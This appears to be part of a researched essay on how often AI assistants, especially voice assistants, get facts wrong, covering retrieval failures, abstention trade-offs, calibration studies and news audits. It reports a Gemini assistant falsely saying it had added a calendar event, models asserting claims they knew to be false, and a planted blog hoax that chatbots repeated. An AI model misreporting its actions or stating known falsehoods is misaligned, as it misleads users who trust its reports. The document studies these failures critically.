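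Names cause a different kind of mistake. In Mehta and colleagues' hardest case, a viewer asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" but means *Jurassic World Rebirth*. Exact matching returns the wrong title, and nothing flags the mistake. A check for invented titles would also miss it, because the returned film is real and in the catalogue.

Such a mix-up can do serious harm when it involves people. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 over an AI Overview, one of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. He alleges that it falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, apparently after confusing him with another man who has the same last name. A First Nation near Halifax had cancelled one of his concerts because of the summary, and later apologised. The claims have not been tested in court. If the confusion happened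 as reported, the convictions were real but the summary attributed them to the wrong man.

The failure that is easiest to understand is a stale page, such as one that gives the Eiffel Tower's old height of 324 metres. An assistant can prioritise newer pages, but it still has trouble when sources disagree. When asked what year the Bob Marley Museum opened, AI Overviews gave 1987 instead of 1986. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* traces the answer to a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

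Anyone can also plant a false source. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, wrote on his blog that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a nonexistent championship. Futurism reported that within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain wrote, in an account reprinted by the Namibian Sun (2026), that some chatbots noted the article might be a joke. After he added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

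The trick worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject, so a search had no better page to find. This is a particular problem for trivia, because an obscure fact may appear on only one page, with no second source to contradict a mistake or a hoax. Yet obscure facts are where retrieval should help most. Restricting the search to licensed publishers would have kept Germain's blog out, but would also have left many obscure questions unanswered.

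Finally, the model may retrieve the right page and still give a wrong answer. The Decoder describes two such cases that The New York Times found in Google's AI Overviews, neither of which better sources would have prevented. In one, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the summary said there was no record of his induction. In the other, a user asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, and Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

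### How many errors remain

The largest recent measurement in these sources comes from the same investigation. The Times asked Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that OpenAI assembled. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

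| Result | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews that answered the question correctly | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews not fully supported by their linked sources | 37% | 56% |

With Gemini 3, about one overview in eleven gave a wrong answer to a hard question, and only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. The other third were unsupported, but not necessarily false. Oumi checked only whether the direct answer was true, so nobody knows how many of the additional claims were wrong.

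Accuracy rose while support fell, perhaps because the newer model learned more facts in training and relies less on the retrieved pages. That would make its answers more accurate on average but harder to verify. Oumi suggests instead that models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more. Its test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Google called the study flawed, and some of its objections have merit. SimpleQA contains some wrong answers, and its questions are harder than ordinary searches because OpenAI picked ones that at least one model had failed. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. The questions are also trivia, whereas other tests of assistants have used news, including those by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, and by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC.

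The figures for support are less reliable than those for accuracy. Oumi assumed that Gemini was given only the page titles, addresses and text fragments that Google linked to. If Gemini was given more of each page, some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported did have a source. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether claims were supported. It describes checking only 25 accurate overviews by hand, in which HallOumi++ had made few mistakes.

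Retrieval probably reduces errors. Google says that Gemini is more accurate with web search than from memory. Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, mentions an internal Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. If the model could not search in that test, and the questions were about as hard as those in the AI Overviews study, searching removed roughly two-thirds of its errors. Error rates with retrieval can be much higher in specialist fields. *SoK* cites a 2024 study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, despite their makers' assurances.

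AI Overviews are written summaries, usually longer than a spoken answer, and a longer answer has more room for unsupported claims. If each claim has a 67% chance of being supported and the claims are independent, a three-claim answer is fully supported only 30% of the time, compared with 67% for a single-claim answer. Real claims are not independent, and the sentence that answers the question is probably better supported than the details around it, so the advantage of brevity may be larger than this. A voice assistant could avoid many unsupported claims by stopping once it has answered the question.

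## The case for answering despite some errors

Even an assistant that searches first will sometimes find nothing that settles the question. A company can have it say so, or let it answer anyway and accept that some answers will be wrong. The case for answering is that a refusal doesn't help the user either. People may be better off with an assistant that answers most questions, usually correctly, than with one that answers few but is almost never wrong.

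### Who makes the case

Amazon previewed an LLM-based Alexa in 2023 and wrote that "Alexa will make mistakes" but would keep getting better. Engadget's *Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven* reports that when a reporter asked Amazon's Daniel Rausch about hallucination at the launch of Alexa+, he replied that "every piece of software makes mistakes" and that Amazon was working hard to ground Alexa in knowledge. Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* tells users that Gemini can answer many more questions than Google Assistant but "might not always get it right".

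OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in Salesforce's 2023 interview *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said developers could stop a model from saying anything it wasn't completely sure of, but it "won't have the magic that people like so much". He was talking about creativity, so his point applies better to requests for bedtime stories than to factual questions, such as the height of a tower.

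Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, told Fortune (2024) that models can be useful before anyone solves hallucination, because people are used to products that work despite some faults. His examples were Google's list of links and the citations in Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both let people check an answer on a screen, which many smart speakers don't have.

The older assistants were a weak alternative. They gave false answers too, and Tom's Guide's *Google apologizes and promises 'major improvements' in response to Home speaker debacle* describes speakers running Google Assistant that responded to commands only sporadically. Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, said at the Alexa+ launch that until then "we have been limited by the technology" (Fortune's *Amazon's Panos Panay debuts the new AI-powered Alexa* (2025)). Google reports that people were "more successful" with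 Gemini in side-by-side tests, but gives no error or refusal rate for either assistant, so it is hard to say how much better the new assistants are.

People and reference works also make mistakes. Sources disagreed about when the Bob Marley Museum opened before any model repeated the wrong year. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May 2025 that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He called this a suspicion and said it depends on how one measures it. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) describes the claim as limited to well-defined factual settings. Even if he is right, the comparison that matters to a user is with what they would otherwise have done, such as looking the fact up on a phone or asking a friend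 who might admit to not knowing.

Supporters also expect models to improve, and models have improved, though more slowly than some predicted. In June 2023, a professor in Delhi told Altman that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. According to Fortune (2023), Altman expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" within about two years, and expected people to have stopped talking about it by then. Habib's estimate in April 2024 was one year. In 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, still called it a "second opinion" and advised users to double-check its answers. The Free Press Journal reported that about 10% of responses from GPT-5, OpenAI's new model at the time, were wrong.

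Some executives at the same companies have set stricter standards. Shortly before Alexa+ launched, Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, said that hallucinations had to be "close to zero" (Engadget's *Amazon's AI lead says technical issues are holding back Alexa AI*). Anish Kattukaran, who runs Google's home products, said in Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* that simple commands must "work 10 out of 10 times". Google therefore handles lights and timers with a pared-down system and keeps open-ended conversation in a separate mode. A company can accept some errors and still hold to strict standards if it demands more certainty where mistakes do more harm.

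### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and silence counts as zero. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero, and so better than silence, when

p > c / (b + c)

Only the ratio of c to b matters. The values below are illustrative.

| Situation | b | c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
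|---|---|---|---|
| A casual question, such as when a film came out | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A question where a mistake could do harm, such as whether leftovers are safe to eat | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| A fun fact that nobody asked for | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |

A false fun fact does no more harm here than a wrong film date, but the threshold for offering one is much higher because a true fun fact has so little value. The rule therefore supports answering many of the questions people ask, but it sets almost as high a standard for volunteered facts as for answers about food safety.

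Scoring silence as zero may understate the case for answering, because someone who asks a question and gets no answer has wasted their time. If the harm from silence is s, the threshold for answering falls to (c − s)/(b + c). In the food-safety example, setting s at 1 lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%. For a fun fact, s is zero because going without the answer does no harm.

But after a refusal, people know to look elsewhere, while a false answer gives them a reason to stop looking. A PhoneArena writer described Gemini reporting that it had added a calendar event when it had not, and preferred an error message because it at least shows that something went wrong. A false fact can go unnoticed in the same way as that failed action. A refusal is probably only a small inconvenience for someone who has a phone with them.

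Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers, and that penalty follows the same rule. Each question would include a confidence target, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives a threshold of t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9, as in the first two rows of the table. For a target of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

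Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the target because no single model can be best for every possible target when none is stated. Ideally, they write, the penalty would reflect real harm, but that harm depends on the application and its users, so they accept somewhat arbitrary targets. A company building a voice assistant is in a better position than a test designer because it can set one target for film trivia and another for food safety.

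The rule applies to each answer separately, so an assistant's average accuracy is a poor guide to when it should answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a mistake loses nine, and an assistant gets 91 of 100 questions right. If it answers all of them, it scores 91 − 81 = 10. That 91% average could come from a 99% chance of being right on 80 of the questions and a 59% chance on the other 20. In that case, the assistant could raise its expected score to 72 by answering only the 80, provided it can tell which 20 to skip.

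### Whether models know when they are right

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Habib told Fortune that models are surprisingly well calibrated before companies tune them to human preferences, and that this tuning undoes the calibration. On his account, developers need only preserve the calibration that models have before tuning.

Some current models still rate their answers far too confidently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 100. In the simpler of two conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a rating of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but only 83% of them were right. An assistant that spoke every answer rated 90 or more would have spoken all 123. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, the 102 right and 21 wrong answers total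 −87, while silence scores 0. Lowering the ratings to match the real accuracy wouldn't help much, because nearly all of them were the same and would fall below the threshold together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and spread its ratings more widely, which a company would need to separate good answers from bad.

Smaller models may be less suitable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than some older models and always saying 50%. More reasoning also improved scores modestly in the GPT-5 family. Both findings are a problem for voice assistants, because the need for quick replies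 favors smaller models and less reasoning.

Retrieval doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A model tested with retrieved text in *CalibraRL* (2026) had an average gap of about 32 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, and gave many of its wrong answers with more than 80% confidence. It also declined to answer some questions that it usually got right when it did answer.

Models can also fail to act on the doubts they state. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would gain 1 point and a wrong one would lose from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

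Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves instead of leaving it to the models, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, this improved the scores of all ten models under heavy penalties. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero, but Gemini 3 Flash rose only from −0.52 to −0.17. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, so the rule kept many of its wrong answers. No model did better than it would have by refusing every question. These questions are much harder than the ones people ask a voice assistant, and a model would answer more ordinary questions correctly.

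Other evidence is more encouraging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstains more when it is less confident. Without instructions, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 39% confidence. That threshold is right only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good, which is too lenient even for film trivia. When researchers gave it an explicit threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. Models may follow a stated threshold more easily than one they have to work out from a penalty.

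### Fewer errors, more refusals

A company can lower its assistant's error rate by having it refuse some questions, and better methods require fewer refusals. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B, a small open model that answered trivia questions from memory. In one version, the model judged whether its own answer was true, and software converted the strength of that judgement into a probability. In the other, the team trained a separate scorer on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. Both versions answered only if the estimated chance of being right exceeded a set threshold. The results below are averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

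| Per 1,000 trivia questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own answers | 156 | 46 | 798 |
| Separately trained scorer | 264 | 45 | 691 |

The trained scorer released over 100 more right answers without releasing more wrong ones. It still left more than two-thirds of the questions unanswered, and about one in seven of the answers it released was wrong. Automatic grading probably overstates the errors somewhat, because it rejects valid answers with unexpected wording.

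On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the scorer did better than the model's own judgement but worse than refusing every question. Terven and colleagues had fitted the scorer's probabilities to the trivia set, and the fit didn't carry over well. This matters for a voice assistant because it gets questions of every kind. The team also tried training the model itself to abstain, but this brought no consistent gains.

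Others report more success with training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to match their confidence to their accuracy abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, so they gave fewer false answers, and none at 100%. They kept their accuracy when the threshold was zero. But the main test was in mathematics, where a model can often check its own steps, and it can't check a birthday that way. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that many such methods build in a fixed attitude to risk, and proposes training models to follow whatever target the prompt sets. An assistant would need that flexibility to treat questions about film dates and leftovers differently.

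### Whether a warning reaches the kitchen

Companies also tell people to check answers, to reduce the harm from wrong ones. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) warn that Alexa may "get things wrong" and do not guarantee the accuracy of its content, including traffic, health and stock information. They cap Amazon's total liability at $50 unless the law requires otherwise. Google's early-access notice for Gemini for Home, quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant starts rolling out in Early Access*, said answers might be out of date or wrong and that it was "safest to check factual responses before relying on them".

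Most people who hear the answers will probably never see these warnings. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, one person sets up the assistant in a phone app and acknowledges the disclosures there, and then everyone in the home can use it. Under Amazon's terms, the account holder agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa through the account. A child or a guest may not know that a language model writes the answers. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

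Even the person who tapped through the disclosures may not remember them months later, while cooking. Google's help page suggests asking Gemini what can replace vanilla in a cake. To check the reply, the cook would have to wash their hands, find a phone and search, which is the work the speaker was meant to save. When a company estimates the harm a wrong answer could do, it should assume that the listener won't check.

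In an earlier trial on its speakers, Google played a chime before each AI-powered answer and told participants in writing to double-check such answers and not to rely on them as medical or legal advice. Everyone in the room hears a chime at the right moment, but a guest who hasn't read the instructions won't know what it means. The chime was also more informative when only some answers came from a language model, because a chime before almost every answer wouldn't help anyone tell which ones to doubt. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a design guide that uses Gemini's written disclaimer as an example, cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them on their actual users.

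## How often assistants get facts wrong

The rule for when an assistant should answer requires an estimate of how likely the assistant is to be wrong. A single test can yield several error rates, depending on what the tester divides the number of mistakes by.

### What an error rate counts

Suppose people ask an assistant 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its error rate can then be any of these:

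| Mistakes as a share of | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions asked | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Questions it tried to answer | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 30 / 40 | 75% |

The share of attempted answers that are wrong matters most to a listener, since it is the chance that the answer they just heard is wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly can fall without any answer becoming more reliable. If the assistant refused to answer a random half of the questions, it would make 15 mistakes per 100 questions instead of 30, but a third of its answers would still be wrong.

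The 75% is how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when it doesn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls this the hallucination rate. It helps in judging whether a model can decline to answer, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

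Testers also have to decide whether to count errors per answer or per claim. If an answer makes three claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. The same assistant then has an error rate of 5% per claim and 14% per answer. This is close to the worst case, since the share of fully correct answers could range from 85%, if no answer contained more than one error, to 95%, if errors always came three at a time.

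### Scores on hard questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. A wrong answer therefore counts as much as a right one, as in the earlier example of a casual question about a film.

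Models have improved much on this test in a year. When the company launched it in November 2025, all but three models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the leaders were right only slightly more often than wrong. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on this harder version with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

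The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and scored 46, so it got 22% wrong. Carbon scored 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
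| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but the share of wrong answers among those it gives is more than three times as large. It scores higher than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. At the nine-to-one penalty used earlier for food-safety questions, Carbon would still score above zero, while Fable 5.1 would score far below it. For a voice assistant, Carbon's tendency to decline questions is worth more than Fable 5.1's additional correct answers, at least if that tendency carries over to spoken questions.

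A newer model can also be more accurate but less reliable than its predecessor. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so the net score did not change. Anthropic describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

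Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor. The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it failed to give the right one, so the 92% does not mean that nearly all of the older model's answers were false.

The questions in SimpleQA Verified are closer to what someone might ask a smart speaker. Google built this set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Oumi used to test AI Overviews. Google removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 15% of the questions are about art, 12% about sports, 11% about geography and 10% about music. Most of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places.

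Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test on many models, reports the share of questions answered correctly. Google combines that share with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a model scores higher by declining a question than by answering it wrong. The two methods can rank models differently.

The tester's wording of the question also makes a large difference. When Epoch AI asked the bare question, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Haiku could therefore have been right or wrong on at most 18% of the questions, which gives it a low score by Epoch AI's measure but also limits its errors. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was "a guessing game" with no penalty for mistakes. Among the models it tested again, the average refusal rate fell from 15%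 to under 1%.

That is a sensible way to measure what models know, but the scores are a poor guide to how a product would behave, since no company would tell its assistant to guess at every question. The change also shows that a company can alter how often its assistant declines to answer by adding a few sentences to the instructions, without training a new model, though it may not then decline the right questions.

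Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the leading models, answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. This score predates Epoch AI's new instruction, so the remaining 29.8% includes both wrong answers and refusals.

Google DeepMind (2025) calculates a model's score on its FACTS suite as the average accuracy on four tests. One asks questions that the model must answer from memory, one lets it search the web, one checks whether its answers stay within a supplied document, and one uses images. At the launch in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. It scored 83.8% with search, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% for keeping to a document and 46.1% on images, so the image test, which is irrelevant to a speaker with no camera, lowered its average.

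The newer model scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at answering from memory (76.4%, up from 63.2%) but lower at keeping to a document (69.0%, down from 74.2%). Oumi's test of AI Overviews showed the same pattern when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, with more correct answers but fewer of them supported by the linked pages. Because two different tests show this pattern, Oumi's result is less likely to have come only from its method of judging support. A company that relies on retrieval should test whether a new model still keeps to its sources, even if it answers more accurately from memory than the old one.

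### From hard questions to ordinary ones

All of these scores overstate how often an assistant would be wrong about ordinary matters, because the test makers chose questions that models find hard. A test needs such questions to tell good models apart. OpenAI picked the original SimpleQA questions for their difficulty, and according to Epoch AI, Google then filtered some of them again to be hard for three later models. AA-Omniscience leaves out questions that had become easy.

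The size of the overstatement depends on how often people ask hard questions. Suppose 95% of the questions put to an assistant are easy, and it gets 1% of those wrong. Suppose the other 5% are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and it gets 22% of those wrong, like Fable 5.1. Its overall error rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 22% ≈ 2%

More than half of the assistant's mistakes would come from 5% of questions. The 95% and the 1% are guesses, but a similar mixture probably explains why people find these assistants mostly right in daily use while the same models fail a large part of a benchmark.

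Facts that an assistant volunteers are a different case because many of them are obscure. If half of the fun facts an assistant offered were as hard as the benchmark questions, the same calculation would give an error rate of about 11.5%. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes an Anthropic test that comes close to this situation. It asks, in twelve languages, about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. Mythos Preview was unsure about 55.2% of the questions and answered 12.1% wrongly. If it got the rest right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

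Other features of the tests make assistants look more accurate than they are. The questions are supplied as clean text, whereas a voice assistant has to recognize speech, sometimes over background noise. Artificial Analysis measured the leading scores with the models set to reason at length, which a spoken conversation rarely allows. The questions also have settled answers, so the tests don't measure errors from outdated information, such as last year's opening hours.

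SimpleQA Verified's grading is also lenient about the details models often add to their answers, because the grader checks only whether an answer contains the correct piece of information. A model that gives the right year for a museum's opening and then invents a story about the ceremony still gets the point. A voice assistant that added two sentences of detail to each correct answer could therefore tell its users many false things and still get a perfect score.

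### Twenty false claims put to three voice products

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of ChatGPT Voice, Alexa+ and Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Google's chatbot. The test used 20 false claims that were circulating online, five each about health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. NewsGuard put each claim to each assistant in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked whether the claim was true. A "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true and asked how or why it had happened. A "malign" prompt asked for a script presenting the claim as true, often in the style of a radio report.

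Across all 60 tests of each product, Gemini Live repeated the falsehood 14 times (23%), ChatGPT Voice 13 times (22%) and Alexa+ never. Most failures came from the malign prompts, which test whether a product will comply with a bad request. That has little to do with how often it invents facts when someone asks an honest question. A user who asks for a fake radio report and gets one hasn't been misled, though people who hear the recording later might be.

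The article's opening gives failure rates on the malign prompts of 45% for ChatGPT Voice and 50% for Gemini Live, but a later paragraph reverses the two figures. Each product received 20 such prompts, so one failed nine times and the other ten. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of failures on the innocent and leading prompts combined.

| Falsehoods repeated in the 40 innocent and leading tests | Gemini Live | ChatGPT Voice | Alexa+ |
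|---|---|---|---|
| If the opening is right | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| If the later paragraph is right | 5 (12.5%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0 |

Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice repeated a false claim in roughly one in ten of the tests in which nobody asked them to write a falsehood. That is less than half the headline rate, but still high for someone who asks a speaker whether a rumour is true. The leading prompts probably account for a good part of it, since in those the user asks the model to explain an event that never took place.

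Alexa+'s lead is much clearer on the malign prompts, which ask the assistant to write a falsehood, than on the others. It had no failures on the 20 malign prompts, compared with nine or ten for its competitors, and that gap is very unlikely to be luck. On the 40 other tests it had no failures compared with four, which could be luck. If two products were equally prone to fail and had four failures between them, all four would come from a given one of them about once in 17 times.

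NewsGuard credits the result to accurate news sources. Amazon's Leila Rouhi told NewsGuard that agreements with news publishers inform Alexa+'s answers, and also mentioned guardrails and continual testing. The sources may well help, but Google has its own search engine, so access to good reporting alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Alexa+ may refuse to answer more often. NewsGuard distinguished between debunking a claim and avoiding the question, but counted only a repeated falsehood as a failure, so an assistant that declined to discuss the news at all would also have scored 0%. Blachez and colleagues write that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which is more useful than a refusal, but they don't give a figure.

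Error rates also varied by subject. Gemini Live repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 tests and ChatGPT Voice in 5 of 15, but on health claims Gemini Live failed once and ChatGPT Voice not at all. ChatGPT Voice corrected the claim when NewsGuard asked it for a radio segment arguing that the hepatitis B vaccine was unsafe. But both assistants produced a segment about Ukrainian oligarchs' children dying in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims. The health claims may be better known and so easier to recognise, or the companies may have trained their models more heavily on them.

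People had made up all 20 falsehoods before any model repeated them, so none was a fabricated fact in the sense used here. The audit therefore measures resistance to known rumours. Developers can also observe a model's willingness to assert a falsehood on request separately from its ignorance. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did.

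### News questions and viral claims in text assistants

The largest audit of assistants' answers about the news, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), built on earlier work by the BBC and tested written rather than spoken answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, a third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information.

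The one-fifth figure is the relevant one for a company worried about false facts, because the larger figure includes answers that were accurate but cited the wrong page, left out context or didn't clearly separate fact from opinion. Even the one-fifth figure combines invented facts with outdated ones, which need different remedies. A newer source fixes an outdated fact but may not help with an invented one. The products have also switched to newer models since October 2025.

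The one-fifth figure is the share of answers with at least one major error, and a written answer about the news can make many claims. If a typical answer made ten claims, which is a guess, and errors were independent, the error rate would be about 2% per claim. A spoken answer of three claims would then have a major error about 6% of the time. The rate per claim is close to the 2% calculated above for a mixture of easy and hard questions, but both calculations rest on guesses and the agreement may be a coincidence. The main claim in an answer may also be more reliable than the details around it, or less reliable if the news has just broken.

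In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began testing Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models on a harder kind of question. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and asked it just before publishing their article and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months.

This count of cases comes without a total number of questions, so it can't be turned into an error rate. One case can also include several models. In one, four models mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march. Of the 33 cases from before publication, 27 concerned what a picture or video showed, such as an AI-generated photograph of a broken aircraft window that several models thought was real. People rarely ask a smart speaker that kind of question.

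The cases that involved only words are more relevant. One Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It correctly said there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Publishing a correction helped, but not always. All the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window got it right after Full Fact published its article. Grok's answers dropped one false claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then included another, that he was not the mayor. Two Gemini models still treated a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

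OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for software developers, which differs from the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves, a reasonable complaint given how many of the errors were about pictures. Google also said that the models were out of date, which is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to the 2.5 generation. It retested the claims on the Gemini website and found them "consistently debunked". But it did this after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when many of the fact checks were already online for Gemini to find. The retest therefore shows how well Gemini repeats published corrections, which aren't available to someone who asks about a rumour on the day it spreads.

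### What people ask in ordinary use

News audits and benchmarks use questions chosen by testers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead checked the factual claims in 50 random conversations from PRISM, a collection in which paid participants from many countries chatted with language models, mostly about subjects they chose themselves. They spent up to 30 minutes checking each claim.

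The researchers found 12 responses with factual claims, and 9 of them (75%) contained at least one error. The models are old, though. The PRISM conversations date from late 2023 and involved about 20 models of that period, including GPT-4 and several much weaker ones. With only 12 responses, the underlying rate for those models could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%. The count is per response, so a long response with one wrong number counts the same as one that is false throughout. When the researchers could find no reputable source for a claim within half an hour, they treated it as probably unsubstantiated, so a few of the claims counted as errors may have been true.

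Most of the mistakes were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Some were widely repeated statistics that even reputable reference works get wrong. A model could have learned these from its training text, and retrieval would not necessarily correct them. Two mistakes were about health, one of which was an underestimate of how many women die in pregnancy in the United States. In two other cases, a model claimed it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to.

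Participants in PRISM chose between responses from different models, and in two cases the participant picked the one with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught a model inventing things, but only after testing it repeatedly. In the accompanying survey, 49% of the 1,500 participants asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that people who want accurate answers may still train models to be less accurate by rewarding errors they don't notice. Two cases are very weak evidence for that, though the Lisbon annotators who preferred GPT-4's fun facts to more truthful ones behaved similarly.

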